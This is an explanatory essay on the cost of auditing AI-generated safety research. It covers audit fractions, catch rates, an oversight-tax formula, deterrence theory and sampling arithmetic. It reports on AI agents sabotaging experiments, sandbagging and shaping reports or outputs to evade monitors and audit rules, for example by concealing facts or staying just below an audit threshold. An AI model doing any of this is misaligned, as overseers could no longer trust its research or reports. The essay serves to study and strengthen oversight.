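# Audit Budgets and the Cost of Verifying AI-Generated Research

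## What has to be checked and how the cost is counted

Companies that build AI systems now hand a large part of their own research to AI agents, which are programs that write code, run experiments and report the results with little human direction. Some of that research is meant to make AI safe. Before a company relies on the results, someone has to check whether they are sound, which takes expert time, computing power and money.

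Suppose a laboratory asks an agent whether an attacker could plant a hidden behaviour in a language model through training data that look harmless. A week later the agent hands in its code, logs, results and a report concluding that the attack does not work. If the conclusion is right, the laboratory can skip building a filter for such data, but if it is wrong, skipping the filter leaves the laboratory open to an attack it believes it has ruled out. The report reads equally well in both cases. The laboratory can accept the report, have another model read it, give it to an expert for a day, or repeat the experiment, and the costs of these options differ widely.

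The problem hardly arises in some fields, such as formal mathematics, where an agent can pass its proof to a program that accepts or rejects every step. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out research, treats such proofs as the purest case of a claim that a machine can check. There is usually no such program for checking an experiment on a language model.

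### Honest error and sabotage

The agent may have made a mistake without any bad intent. Ding and colleagues list some common ones: a comparison against a weak rival method, a run that nobody can reproduce, an invented citation, and a result picked afterwards from many attempts.

Sabotage is deliberate action by the researcher, human or AI, that leads a project to a wrong conclusion. A model may have picked up aims its developer never intended, which would give it a reason to sabotage research that could expose them. According to *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of covertly underperforming. The study, run largely from the safety organisation Redwood Research, therefore used a human expert as the saboteur. Its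 instructions to the auditors gave four examples of sabotage: poor experimental design, bugs that shift the results, misleading presentation, and answering a different question from the one posed. The instructions excluded untidy code, mistakes that the researcher corrected in time, and small errors that did not change the main conclusion.

Each of these forms of sabotage resembles something a hurried researcher could do in good faith. For example, in one project the saboteur was supposed to plant a hidden behaviour in a model, much as in the case above. The saboteur did not use prefilling (writing the opening words of the model's answer for it), although it was available, and so reported a false failure. The saboteur also shrank the effect by training the model on 10,000 samples, when the honest version of the experiment had used 20,000.

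Whether a flaw is an honest mistake or sabotage hardly matters for the decision about this one report, since the conclusion is wrong either way, but it matters a great deal for what the laboratory does next. If the flaw was an honest mistake, the laboratory corrects the experiment and perhaps adds a test, whereas sabotage casts doubt on everything else the same agent has produced, and someone has to go back through it. An auditor who notices the missing technique has established that the result is unreliable but has learned little about why, so determining intent takes more hours, on the same project and on others.

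Sabotage is also harder to find than honest mistakes, which aren't placed to avoid detection and often cause a crash or an absurd number. A saboteur avoids the places where an auditor looks first, and may spoil only the few projects where a flaw is easy to hide. Shenoy and colleagues found suggestive evidence that auditors identify less sabotage when the saboteur can choose which experiments to attack.

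### The terms of an audit

An *audit* is an examination of one piece of research, by a person or a model, to find out whether its conclusion can be trusted. For example, an engineer might spend an afternoon on an agent's report and decide whether the laboratory may act on it. The *audit budget* is all the expert time, compute and money set aside for audits over a period. The *audit fraction*, *f*, is the share of outputs that experts audit. If agents finish 200 projects in a month and experts audit ten of them, *f* is 0.05.

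The auditor examines the *research trace*, the record of a project, which consists of its code, logs, file changes, results and final report. In the Redwood study, the trace contained timestamped file changes and terminal commands, including those run by the researcher's coding agents, but not the researcher's conversations with those agents, so an auditor could see what the researcher did but had to infer why. Outside such a controlled setting, the record is often less complete. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the execution traces or the seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run) that a reader needs to reproduce a result. An auditor who has only the code and gets a different result cannot easily tell whether the difference is due to chance or a flaw. A developer that logs its own agents can have a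 much more complete record, provided it decides to keep the logs before it needs them.

A *trusted model* is one that its developer judges unlikely to deceive its overseers, often because it is weaker, and therefore uses to check other models' work. For example, a laboratory might have last year's model read every log from this year's model. However, the weaker model may not be able to follow the work it is checking.

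The *catch rate*, *d*, is the probability that an audit finds a flaw when one exists. If a laboratory plants flaws in 20 projects and its auditors find 12 of them, *d* is 0.6. The rate depends on what counts as finding a flaw. An auditor may only suspect that something is wrong, which is enough to hold a result back but not to correct it, or may name the flaw exactly. Shenoy and colleagues scored the two separately, giving full credit for a diagnosis only when the auditor's proposed fix would have repaired the experiment.

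The *false-positive rate* is the share of sound projects that an audit wrongly flags. An auditor can always raise the catch rate by becoming more suspicious, but this also produces more false alarms, which soon outnumber the correct flags when sabotage is rare. Suppose ten projects in 1,000 are sabotaged, and audits have a catch rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Auditing all 1,000 will flag eight sabotaged projects and 99 sound ones, and someone must then re-examine all 107.

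Both rates depend on the auditor's threshold for suspicion, so researchers often report a single figure that does not, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUROC*). It is the probability that a checker ranks a random flawed project as more suspicious than a random sound one. If the checker gives the flawed project the higher suspicion score in seven out of ten such pairs, the AUROC is 0.7. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect checker scores 1. The human auditors in the Redwood study reached 0.59, which is not significantly better than chance.

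### Three kinds of cost and one formula

The first thing to count is expert hours. Most of the people who can judge an experiment would otherwise be running one, and a company cannot quickly hire more of them. Code review, which is simpler, already shows signs of strain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as Claude writes more of the code.

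Compute for review is a separate cost. A model reads the trace and writes an assessment, and the developer pays for the text the model processes. Such a review can be cheap enough to run on every project, and the formula below assumes that the developer does so.

An auditor can also re-run all or part of an experiment to see whether the reported result appears again. A re-run can expose a figure that the code never produced, which someone reading only the report might miss. Re-runs are less useful for catching bad design. An experiment that leaves out prefilling will produce the same false failure every time, so spending on re-runs does not replace having an expert judge whether the experiment was the right one.

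The *oversight tax* is the cost of checking divided by the cost of generating what is checked. For one project:

**oversight tax = [*m* + *f*(*hw* + *rG*)] / *G***

The values in the right-hand column are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *G* | cost of generating the project: the agent's compute, the experiments, and the human time spent steering | $10,000 |
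| *m* | cost of having models review the project | $200 |
| *f* | audit fraction | 0.1 |
| *h* | hours an expert spends on one audit | 10 |
| *w* | cost of one hour of that expert's time | $150 |
| *r* | share of the experiment that the auditor re-runs | 0.2 |

One expert audit here costs $3,500: $1,500 for the expert's time (*hw*) and $2,000 for repeated experiments (*rG*). Only one project in ten is audited, so the average per project is $350. Adding $200 for model review gives $550, an oversight tax of 5.5%. If experts audited every project, the total would be $3,700 per project, or 37%.

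Dividing by *G* gives a tax of *m*/*G* + *fhw*/*G* + *fr*. The last term depends only on how often auditors check a project and how much of it they repeat. The middle term grows as research gets cheaper. Suppose better agents bring the cost of the same project down to $1,000 and the cost of model review falls in proportion, to $20, but the expert still needs ten hours to understand what happened. An audit now costs $1,700, the average bill is $190, and the tax has risen from 5.5% to 19%, even though the audit rate hasn't changed.

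The formula counts only spending. Two laboratories can pay the same tax and catch very different shares of the flaws, so the figure is hard to interpret without a catch rate. The formula also leaves out the delay while an audit finishes, and it includes time spent rechecking false alarms only if those hours are counted in *h*.

### How much research AI systems already do

Until recently, outsiders had little data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues observed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that the existing data were mostly scores on capability tests, which may not reflect how much of their research companies have actually automated, or whether human oversight can keep up. Two large developers published their own figures in September 2026.

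Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it uses its computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale Anthropic borrowed from Epoch AI, a research organisation, "led" means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. The share exceeds 90% when it also includes work in which AI collaborates under closer direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works with no human involved. About 30,000 agents were busy at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

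Anthropic made these measurements itself. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, the company sampled 20% of its activities each week in July and had a Claude-based agent classify about 15,000 tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

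In a sample week in July, about 12% of the compute behind this AI-driven work went to safety research, compared with 6% for Anthropic's AI research as a whole. Both figures understate safety's share, because Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

Anthropic also uses an automated monitor to screen every action before its agents carry it out. A second system reviews the activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 a week reach a human. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which a human sees one in every one to two million. That ratio is not an audit fraction, because the monitors are designed to catch threats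 and worrying patterns of behaviour, and are unlikely to flag an agent for comparing its method with a weak rival.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures effort instead. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of model time a day, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary, and it counts managers and infrastructure builders as researchers. The dollar figures are based on customer prices, so *G* may be lower on the company's own books. *G* also includes a good deal of human time. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one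 human intervention.

In the only outside assessment so far, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot retrace how METR reached its estimate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued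 that publishing the details would help others speed up too.

OpenAI's ratio was 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. If someone spent one hour checking each agent-workday, the checking would take roughly 39% of the research organisation's time, assuming eight-hour human days. The real demand would be smaller because agents also spend hours on failed attempts and routine chores that need no audit, but the agents' share of the work was still rising when OpenAI took its measurements.

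## The view that inspecting a small share is enough

If an hour of checking per agent-workday would take more than a third of a research organisation's time, the obvious way to save time is to check only a small part of the work, without announcing which part. Tax offices and bank supervisors already do something like this. Two separate arguments support it. A small chance of a heavy penalty may stop a researcher from cheating at all, and a researcher who cheats many times will probably face an audit eventually, even if each project is unlikely to be audited.

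### Deterrence by rare audits

The first argument comes from economics. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published as an article in 1968, Becker (1974) treated crime as an ordinary choice and assumed that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and effort elsewhere. Society can make the offence less attractive by catching more offenders or by punishing them harder. Catching more offenders takes police, judges and juries, whereas raising a fine costs society almost nothing. If offenders care only about their average outcome, which economists call being risk neutral, then halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves money. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy for such offenders makes conviction very unlikely and the penalty very large.

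In an audit, the chance of conviction is the audit fraction times the catch rate. If a researcher gains *g* by planting a flaw, and suffers a penalty *P* when an auditor finds it, cheating does not pay as long as

**f × d × P > g**

With an audit fraction of 2% and audits that catch every flaw, the penalty has to be more than 50 times the gain, or more than 250 times if audits find only one flaw in five. False alarms raise the figure further, because honest researchers then risk the penalty too, and deterrence depends on how much greater the risk is for dishonest ones. With a false-positive rate of *q*, the condition becomes *f*(*d* − *q*)*P* > *g*. If auditors flag sound projects as often as flawed ones, no penalty is large enough to deter dishonesty.

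A laboratory that receives an agent's report also faces a problem that Townsend analysed for investors and insurers in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). One party knows how a project turned out, and the other can find out only if someone pays for verification. In Townsend's basic version, the contract fixes in advance which outcomes require verification. For example, a firm has to open its books only if it says it cannot pay what it promised on its bonds. Townsend then showed, with an example of two possible outcomes, that verifying bad reports only some of the time can be better. The probability of verification only has to be high enough that a firm with good results would not gain by claiming bad ones. If the penalty for lying has no limit, that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, but not zero, because then nothing would discourage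 lying.

Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, showed that, under very general conditions, the best policy for a government that can observe incomes only at a cost is to audit some reports at random and reward the taxpayers whose reports prove true. The reward allows a smaller penalty. If an audited researcher who passes receives *R*, and auditors raise no false alarms, the condition above becomes *f* × *d* × (*P* + *R*) > *g*.

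These results depend on the auditor sticking to the plan. When deterrence works, auditors find nothing, and an organisation that has paid for a year of clean audits will be tempted to skip the next ones. In work on Italian tax enforcement, Di Porto compared an audit policy that the authority commits to with decentralised enforcement, and calculated the loss from decentralising.

Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) extended the idea from taxpayers to researchers with a simulation in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*. Laboratories that published many papers were more likely to have "child" laboratories, which inherited their habits, so careless and prolific laboratories spread. Without audits, 99.8% of the simulations ended at the highest possible rate of false findings. They then added random audits that removed laboratories with many false findings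 and made their parent and child laboratories more careful. They concluded that such audits could be an affordable way to improve research, and one of the audit rates they tried was a little over 1%. However, the simulation assumed that audits would make related laboratories more careful, so it does not establish that real researchers would respond this way.

### The chance of catching repeated flaws

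The second argument works even if nobody is deterred. Suppose *k* projects contain a flaw and auditors choose projects at random. Each flawed project then has a chance *fd* of exposure and a chance 1 − *fd* of getting through. If the audits are independent of one another, all *k* get through with probability (1 − *fd*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one catch is

**1 − (1 − fd)^k**

Suppose a laboratory's agents have finished 2,500 projects, 50 of them sabotaged, and its experts audit 2% of the total. If an audit always detects sabotage, the chance of catching at least one sabotaged project is about 64%. If an audit detects it only one time in five, the chance is about 18%. The chance would reach 90% only if the saboteur spoiled 114 projects in the first case or 575 in the second.

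The best argument for the small-budget view comes from starting the same calculation with the number of audits. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research to test whether they understand it. They calculated how many randomly chosen pieces the auditors must examine to have a good chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% of the work would fail, 45 audits give a 90% chance, and if 25% would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance. A failure here means that the people responsible don't understand the work, but the same arithmetic applies to sabotage.

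The number of audits needed hardly depends on how much the laboratory produces. With 45 audits, the chance of noticing the problem is practically the same for 1,000 projects as for 100,000, even though the audit fraction falls from 4.5% to 0.045%. An audit team of fixed size can therefore monitor a growing fleet of agents, as long as the question is whether something is wrong with a sizeable share of the work. Rare flaws require many more audits. If one project in 1,000 is sabotaged, a 90% chance of catching at least one takes about 2,300 audits, even if none of them misses. Weak audits also increase the number needed. With a catch rate of 0.2, the 45 audits in the first example become 230.

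### Screening by suspicion

A model can first read every trace at low cost and rank the projects by how suspicious they look. Experts can then audit the most suspicious projects first instead of choosing at random.

*Audits as Evidence* (2019), a statistical study of enforcement, recommends investigating a case only if the estimated probability of a violation exceeds κ/(γ + κ), where κ measures how bad it is to investigate an innocent party and γ how bad it is to miss a guilty one. If missing a sabotaged project is nine times as bad as wasting an audit on a sound one, the threshold is 10%. A laboratory with a fixed number of expert hours has less choice and works down the list until the hours run out.

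How much this helps depends on the ranking. In the sampling formula, the share of flawed projects that reach an auditor replaces *f*. The table gives an example with 10,000 projects, 50 of them flawed, an audit fraction of 2% and a catch rate of 0.2. It assumes that the suspicion scores of sound and flawed projects follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC of the first screen | Flawed projects that reach an auditor | Chance of at least one catch |
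|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.5 (random choice) | 2% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 9% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 39% | 98% |

Even a mediocre screen more than triples the chance of catching a flaw without adding expert hours, but most flaws still go undetected. At an AUROC of 0.7, the experts examine 200 projects, about five of which are flawed, and on average they find one of the five.

The first row describes a saboteur who has learned to make spoiled work look cleaner than ordinary work. The ranking then steers the experts away from the flaws, and they would do better choosing what to audit at random. Any fixed rule for choosing audits gives a saboteur something to learn. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examined cases where the chance of an audit depends on what a report discloses. In about 40% of 600 synthetic cases, the most profitable report concealed something.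 When at least 10% of the auditing ignored the report's content, the truthful report was the most profitable one in 98.4% of cases.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, looked for the same kind of evasion in training. They trained a small language model to please an imperfect automatic scorer. A more reliable scorer audited some of the answers and penalized those whose first score was inflated. In one version, it audited an answer whenever two imperfect scorers disagreed by more than a set amount. For slightly more answers than expected, about 3.7%, the disagreement then fell just below that limit. Wang and colleagues call this a first sign of evasion, but the difference from random auditing was not statistically clear. As the model changed, the targeted rule also led to more audits than planned, selecting 8.2% of answers instead of 5%. Per audit, random selection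 improved the answers about as much as targeting did.

A laboratory can combine the two methods. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) studied an authority that hands out a resource and can check only a fixed number of claims. In their optimal scheme, claims above a cutoff enter a pool, and the authority audits claims from the pool at random. A laboratory using this approach would rank its projects, draw most audits at random from the suspicious ones, and reserve some for the rest, so that projects that look clean could still be audited.

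AI control experiments, which test safeguards on the assumption that a model may be hostile, made the audit fraction a standard quantity. They generally assume that people can audit only a small share of outputs, from a few percent to perhaps a fifth. The cost of such safeguards is called the *control tax*. In *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, Lim (2026) objects that this cost assumes access to logs and traces that an outside checker may not have.

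### Whether a penalty deters an AI system

Deterrence works only on an agent that fears the penalty. An agent that makes an honest mistake is not weighing a gain against a risk, so deterrence does not apply to it. An agent that sabotages on purpose might weigh them, but only if it understands the penalty and cares about the outcome.

Current models respond to penalties when the expected payoffs are calculated for them. In a further experiment, *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* offered models a menu of possible reports with the expected payoff printed next to each. The models overwhelmingly chose to conceal when the audit rule rewarded concealment and to tell the truth when it rewarded honesty. They chose the truthful report much less often when they received only a description of the rule and had to work out the best choice themselves. A laboratory that relies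 on deterrence would therefore have to spell out the penalty, and even then the result may not carry over to a week of research, which is very different from choosing a report from a menu.

A developer can also build the penalty into training, where fines change the model's behavior directly, without the model having to fear them. Wang and colleagues tested Becker's trade-off this way by comparing three schemes with the same expected fine: audits of 2% of answers with a fine of 50, of 5% with a fine of 20, and of 20% with a fine of 5. The schemes did not deter equally, although Becker's reasoning implies they should. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before this training in 66.6% of comparisons without audits, 67.2% with rare, heavy fines, and 71.4% with frequent, light ones.

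The rare, heavy fines halved the part of the score gain that better answers did not justify, from 41% to 20%, but barely improved the answers. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the training method, in which a few heavily fined answers dominate each update. The models had only one to two billion parameters and were answering ordinary prompts, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a frontier model would behave in research. It is still evidence against the version of the small-budget view that keeps audits very rare and compensates with severe fines.

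Becker had allowed for something similar in people. If offenders like taking risks, the chance of conviction matters more to them than the size of the penalty, and he noted that US data on serious crimes fitted this pattern. The cheapest policy then stops lowering the chance of conviction at some point above zero.

The penalty can also fall on people. Bodkin and colleagues propose that a failed audit should stop the release of every system that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem, and that a team that fails repeatedly should lose its right to release anything. They expect staff to prepare by understanding their agents' work better, and cite experimental evidence that people who feel accountable for a decision verify more and rely less on automation. This may reduce honest mistakes and careless approval. It gives a sabotaging agent no reason to stop, although the agent's supervisor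 may be more attentive.

### When one flaw is enough

The sampling formula gives a high chance of a catch only over many flawed projects, and a laboratory often cannot wait that long. For a single flawed project, the chance of a catch is just *fd*, which is 2% in the example with perfect audits and 0.4% with a catch rate of 0.2. On average, the first catch comes at the 50th flawed project in the first case and at the 250th in the second. By then the laboratory may have acted on all the earlier ones. If one of them led it to skip a filter for harmful training data, it may already have trained a model on such data. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw that has reached a trained model may be impossible to detect, and that removing it is expensive because the developer has to train the model again. A saboteur who spoils only two or three decisive results leaves too few flawed projects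 for sampling to be likely to catch any.

Many of the calculations also overstate how reliably audits find flaws. Townsend assumed that verification reveals the truth without error, as did Brzustowski and Erlanson, and the researchers in many control experiments assumed that an audit always finds the flaw. The near-chance score in the Redwood study suggests that experts who read real research traces do far worse. Putting a lower *d* into the formula corrects only part of the error, because the formula treats each miss as random. If auditors always recognise one type of flaw in five and never recognise the other four, the average catch rate is 0.2, but a saboteur who uses only one of those four types can spoil 50 projects, or 5,000, with no chance of being caught.

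Defenders of small budgets can reply that catching sabotage is worth much more than correcting one project, because proof of sabotage discredits the earlier work of every copy of the model. If the laboratory then withdraws all of that work, the penalty grows with every flaw that has slipped through. If the laboratory audits 2% of projects and the audits are perfect, a saboteur that already has 50 equally valuable flawed results in use risks more than it gains by planting another. If audits catch only 20% of the flaws in the projects they cover, the saboteur needs 250 such results in use before the risk outweighs the gain.

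That deterrent comes late, and a model that its developer is about to replace has little influence left to lose. It also requires the auditor to show intent. If the auditor succeeds, re-examining 2,500 earlier projects at ten hours each takes 25,000 expert hours, more than twelve years of work for one person, which a laboratory's budget for 50 audits does not cover.

The other reply is that auditors can inspect a small share of all results and still inspect a large share of the ones that matter. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors choose work for its importance or novelty, and would keep part of the budget for random selection. Suppose 20 projects in 1,000 bear on major decisions. Auditing all 20, plus 2% of the remainder, takes about 40 audits, or 4% of the total. The chance of catching sabotage in an important project rises from *fd* to *d*, a 50-fold increase. A saboteur who knows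 this may move to less important projects, where it can do less damage.

This is a much better use of the same hours, but its success depends heavily on the catch rate. If *d* is 0.2, four out of five flaws in the important projects still get through. A second auditor would raise the chance of catching a flaw to 36%, if the two do not tend to miss the same things. The laboratory also has to know which results are important, and a minor experiment can become important if other work later builds on it. It would therefore make sense to choose what to audit when somebody is about to rely on a result, for example before a large training run or a release, rather than when the agent hands it in.

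## The view that proper checking costs about as much as the research

A laboratory that chooses its audits well needs fewer of them, but each audit still has to be good enough to find the flaw. Some researchers argue that an audit of that quality takes nearly as much work as the research did. People who run their own experiments learn why each step is there as they write the code. When an agent writes the code, nobody gains that understanding, and the auditor has to build it afterwards from the research trace.

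### Rebuilding the reasoning

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) is an essay on research in which a person sets the direction and agents do most of the execution. Feng and Liu argue that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, a problem they call *verification asymmetry*. The reviewer first has to work out what the computation was meant to do, then check each step of the script against that purpose and decide whether each departure is a harmless variant or a real error.

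Once there is a plan, the cost of generating a script grows roughly with its length. The cost of checking it grows with both its length and the depth of its reasoning, because a reviewer who skips a level can miss an error that later steps compound. Checking also requires the same expertise as doing the work. In the Redwood study, an auditor had to know what a good version of the attack would have looked like to see that omitting prefilling mattered, and that knowledge is a large part of designing the experiment.

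Feng and Liu argue for this view but give no measurements. They compare checking with the work a person would otherwise have done, and the cost of that work can differ greatly from the cost of the agent's. Suppose a researcher would have needed 80 hours for the $10,000 project in the earlier example. At $150 an hour, an audit of the same length costs $12,000, an oversight tax of 120%. For the $1,000 version of the project, the same audit is a tax of 1,200%. A laboratory that checked everything this way would save hardly any expert time by using agents, except on attempts it could discard without reading.

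### Postponed checks

Few laboratories will pay that much, so they will postpone some of the checking. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) use the term *verification debt* for the validation work that someone must still finish before anyone can rely on a result. They attribute it to the speed of AI generation and to a shortage of people with enough expertise and attention to evaluate the output. An output's length is a poor guide to how much work it takes to check, since a short answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate.

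An unchecked result becomes a debt only when someone builds on it. Suppose agents finish 200 projects in a month, later work draws on 30 of them, and experts have time to check 10 of those 30. The debt grows by 20 projects that month, although 190 remain unchecked.

Checking a result also takes more work if it is postponed. Sources and earlier decisions become harder to reconstruct, and if the result is wrong, everything that depends on it needs another review. An auditor who examines the report on harmless-looking training data when it arrives has one experiment to check, but an auditor who starts six months later may also have to examine every model that the laboratory trained without a filter. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose keeping a map of which claims rest on which, so that corrections can reach all the dependent work. Agents could draft the map, but experts would have to validate it,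 which would take more of their time.

### A model of the two costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), build a model of the whole economy around a similar imbalance. Each task has a cost to automate, *c_A*, and a cost to verify, *c_H*:

**c_A = H / [K_C × (A + K_IP)]**

**c_H = w(S) × t / S**

In the first equation, *H* is the complexity of the task, *K_C* the stock of compute, *A* public knowledge and *K_IP* a firm's private knowledge. More compute or more knowledge makes automation cheaper. In the second, *S* is the verifier's experience, *w*(*S*) the wage for that experience, and *t* the time until the outcome is known. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, whereas a venture investment may take years to succeed or fail. All of *t* counts as a cost, even if the active checking is brief, because the verifier is responsible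 for the outcome until it is known.

Experienced experts can verify research faster because they can anticipate the outcome, but they also earn higher wages. If an expert works twice as fast for three times the hourly pay, verification costs 50% more.

Dividing the second equation by the first shows that the ratio of verification cost to automation cost is proportional to compute, so if compute doubles and nothing else changes, the ratio doubles too. The model therefore implies that the ratio keeps rising as compute grows, not that checking costs about as much as the research. The oversight tax rose for the same reason in the earlier example, when agents became cheaper.

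People verify a task only if the cost of checking it, *c_H*, is below *B*, the most that anyone will pay for the check. If agents can affordably do 70% of tasks and people can affordably verify 40%, then at least 30% of tasks are affordable to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy agents on such tasks anyway, because the firm keeps the gains while others bear part of the risk. They also expect experienced verifiers to become scarcer, since juniors gain experience by doing the routine work that agents are taking over.

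Part of this conclusion follows from the definitions. When a machine can perform a check, as with a unit test (a short program that confirms that code gives the expected output), Catalini and colleagues count the check as execution. They reserve the term "verification" for checking that needs human judgement, and their equation for its cost has no term for compute. The model describes what follows if much of the checking continues to need human judgement, but it cannot establish that this is true of AI research.

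### Results that nobody can test

How soon people can tell whether a result is true depends heavily on the kind of research. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) compares alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, with other fields by how people evaluate the results. The easiest case is what he calls "number-go-up", where the main question is whether a clear score improved. Normal science is harder, but evaluators can ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes testable predictions. He includes mathematics here because it has strong methods of evaluation. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so people have to judge a claim by thinking about it. His examples include philosophy and futurism, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

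The classification depends on how people can check a claim, regardless of how much thought it took to find. The LessWrong forum discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* includes an example from neuroscience. It takes conceptual thinking to suspect that cells take longer to reabsorb neurotransmitters than the chemicals take to clear the gap between cells, but an experiment could probably test the idea.

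Much alignment research is empirical in this sense. A laboratory can test whether a filter stops an attacker from planting a behaviour in today's models. But if someone argues that a training method will keep a model honest once it is far more capable than any existing model, the laboratory cannot test that decisively before it has to rely on the answer. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating the empirical work and much less so about the conceptual work. He adds that evaluators need higher standards if the AI system may be working against its developers, and that such a system may also withhold good research it could have done. An audit of the finished work would not reveal the withheld research.

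According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, nobody can measure alignment directly, so researchers measure stand-ins such as answers to honesty tests or signals inside the model. Even in empirical work, then, an auditor can confirm that the measurement is right and still misjudge what it implies about alignment, which is a conceptual question.

Combining sound results can also produce a wrong overall assessment. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the misses are independent, all five tests miss it one time in 100,000. If the tests share a weakness and always fail together, they miss it one time in ten. Each of the five reports could pass its own audit, so someone also has to audit how the laboratory combines them. The formula for the oversight tax on a single project leaves out the cost of this additional audit.

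### A research corpus that would take months to review

In the experiment reported in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) of Purdue University gave groups of commercially available coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to literature and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making correct, useful progress. They supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers in optimisation theory and physical science, 22 of which were complete drafts. The agents had also written eight proposals for laboratory programmes in catalysis. The drafts and proposals totalled 1,699 pages.

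The subscriptions cost $800 a month. The first four weeks of usage would have cost more than $15,000 at the providers' pay-per-use prices. Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed that checking each of the 53 items for correctness, novelty and usefulness would take three working days. That adds up to about 160 days, or more than seven months of full-time work for one person. They consider three days short for a careful check of a paper-length draft. At $150 an hour and eight hours a day, the review would cost about $191,000, nearly 13 times the pay-per-use price of the research.

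However, checking would take much less time than human research if a check took three days. Gusev and Bernal Neira say that a typical researcher in these fields publishes a few papers a year. At three a year, a paper takes about 80 working days, so a three-day check would take about 4% as long. Even a 15-day check would take less than 20% as long as the paper. The three days are only an assumption, but the real figure would have to be many times larger for checking to take as long as doing the research by hand.

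Gusev and Bernal Neira had checked part of the corpus themselves and found no major scientific error. Agents had also checked the work. Every result had to pass a review by a fresh agent with no memory of the work, and some results came with machine-checked proofs, although the two researchers had not yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the claims in the drafts. The lack of major errors is weak evidence about the part they had not read. It is also weak evidence about the quality of the human checking, because agents had found and corrected every known error before a person looked at the work, and the researchers did not test whether they would have found the same errors.

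One of those errors was in a checking program that the agents had built to certify bounds on the solutions of standard optimisation problems. They reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 problems, but a later audit by agents found that the program was accepting steps it should have rejected. After the repair, 188 of the earlier records passed, and a new run certified bounds for 203 problems. No bound turned out to be false, but an expert who trusted the certificates without checking them would not have known that some of the justifications were invalid.

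Scientists who use AI in their ordinary work report spending less time on checking. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Among the scientists whose work AI speeds up, 46% use more than a quarter of the time saved to check its output. A scientist who saves eight hours and spends three of them checking is in that group, but still gains five hours. The figure therefore doesn't suggest that checking usually takes up all the time saved, although it measures only the checking scientists do, which may be less than their results need. It does fit a wider concern about validation. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science policymakers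 and funders.

### What reviewers did when code output tripled

Software companies record who reviews each change, so they have better data on what happens when output outgrows the supply of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity as the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged into the product per engineer.

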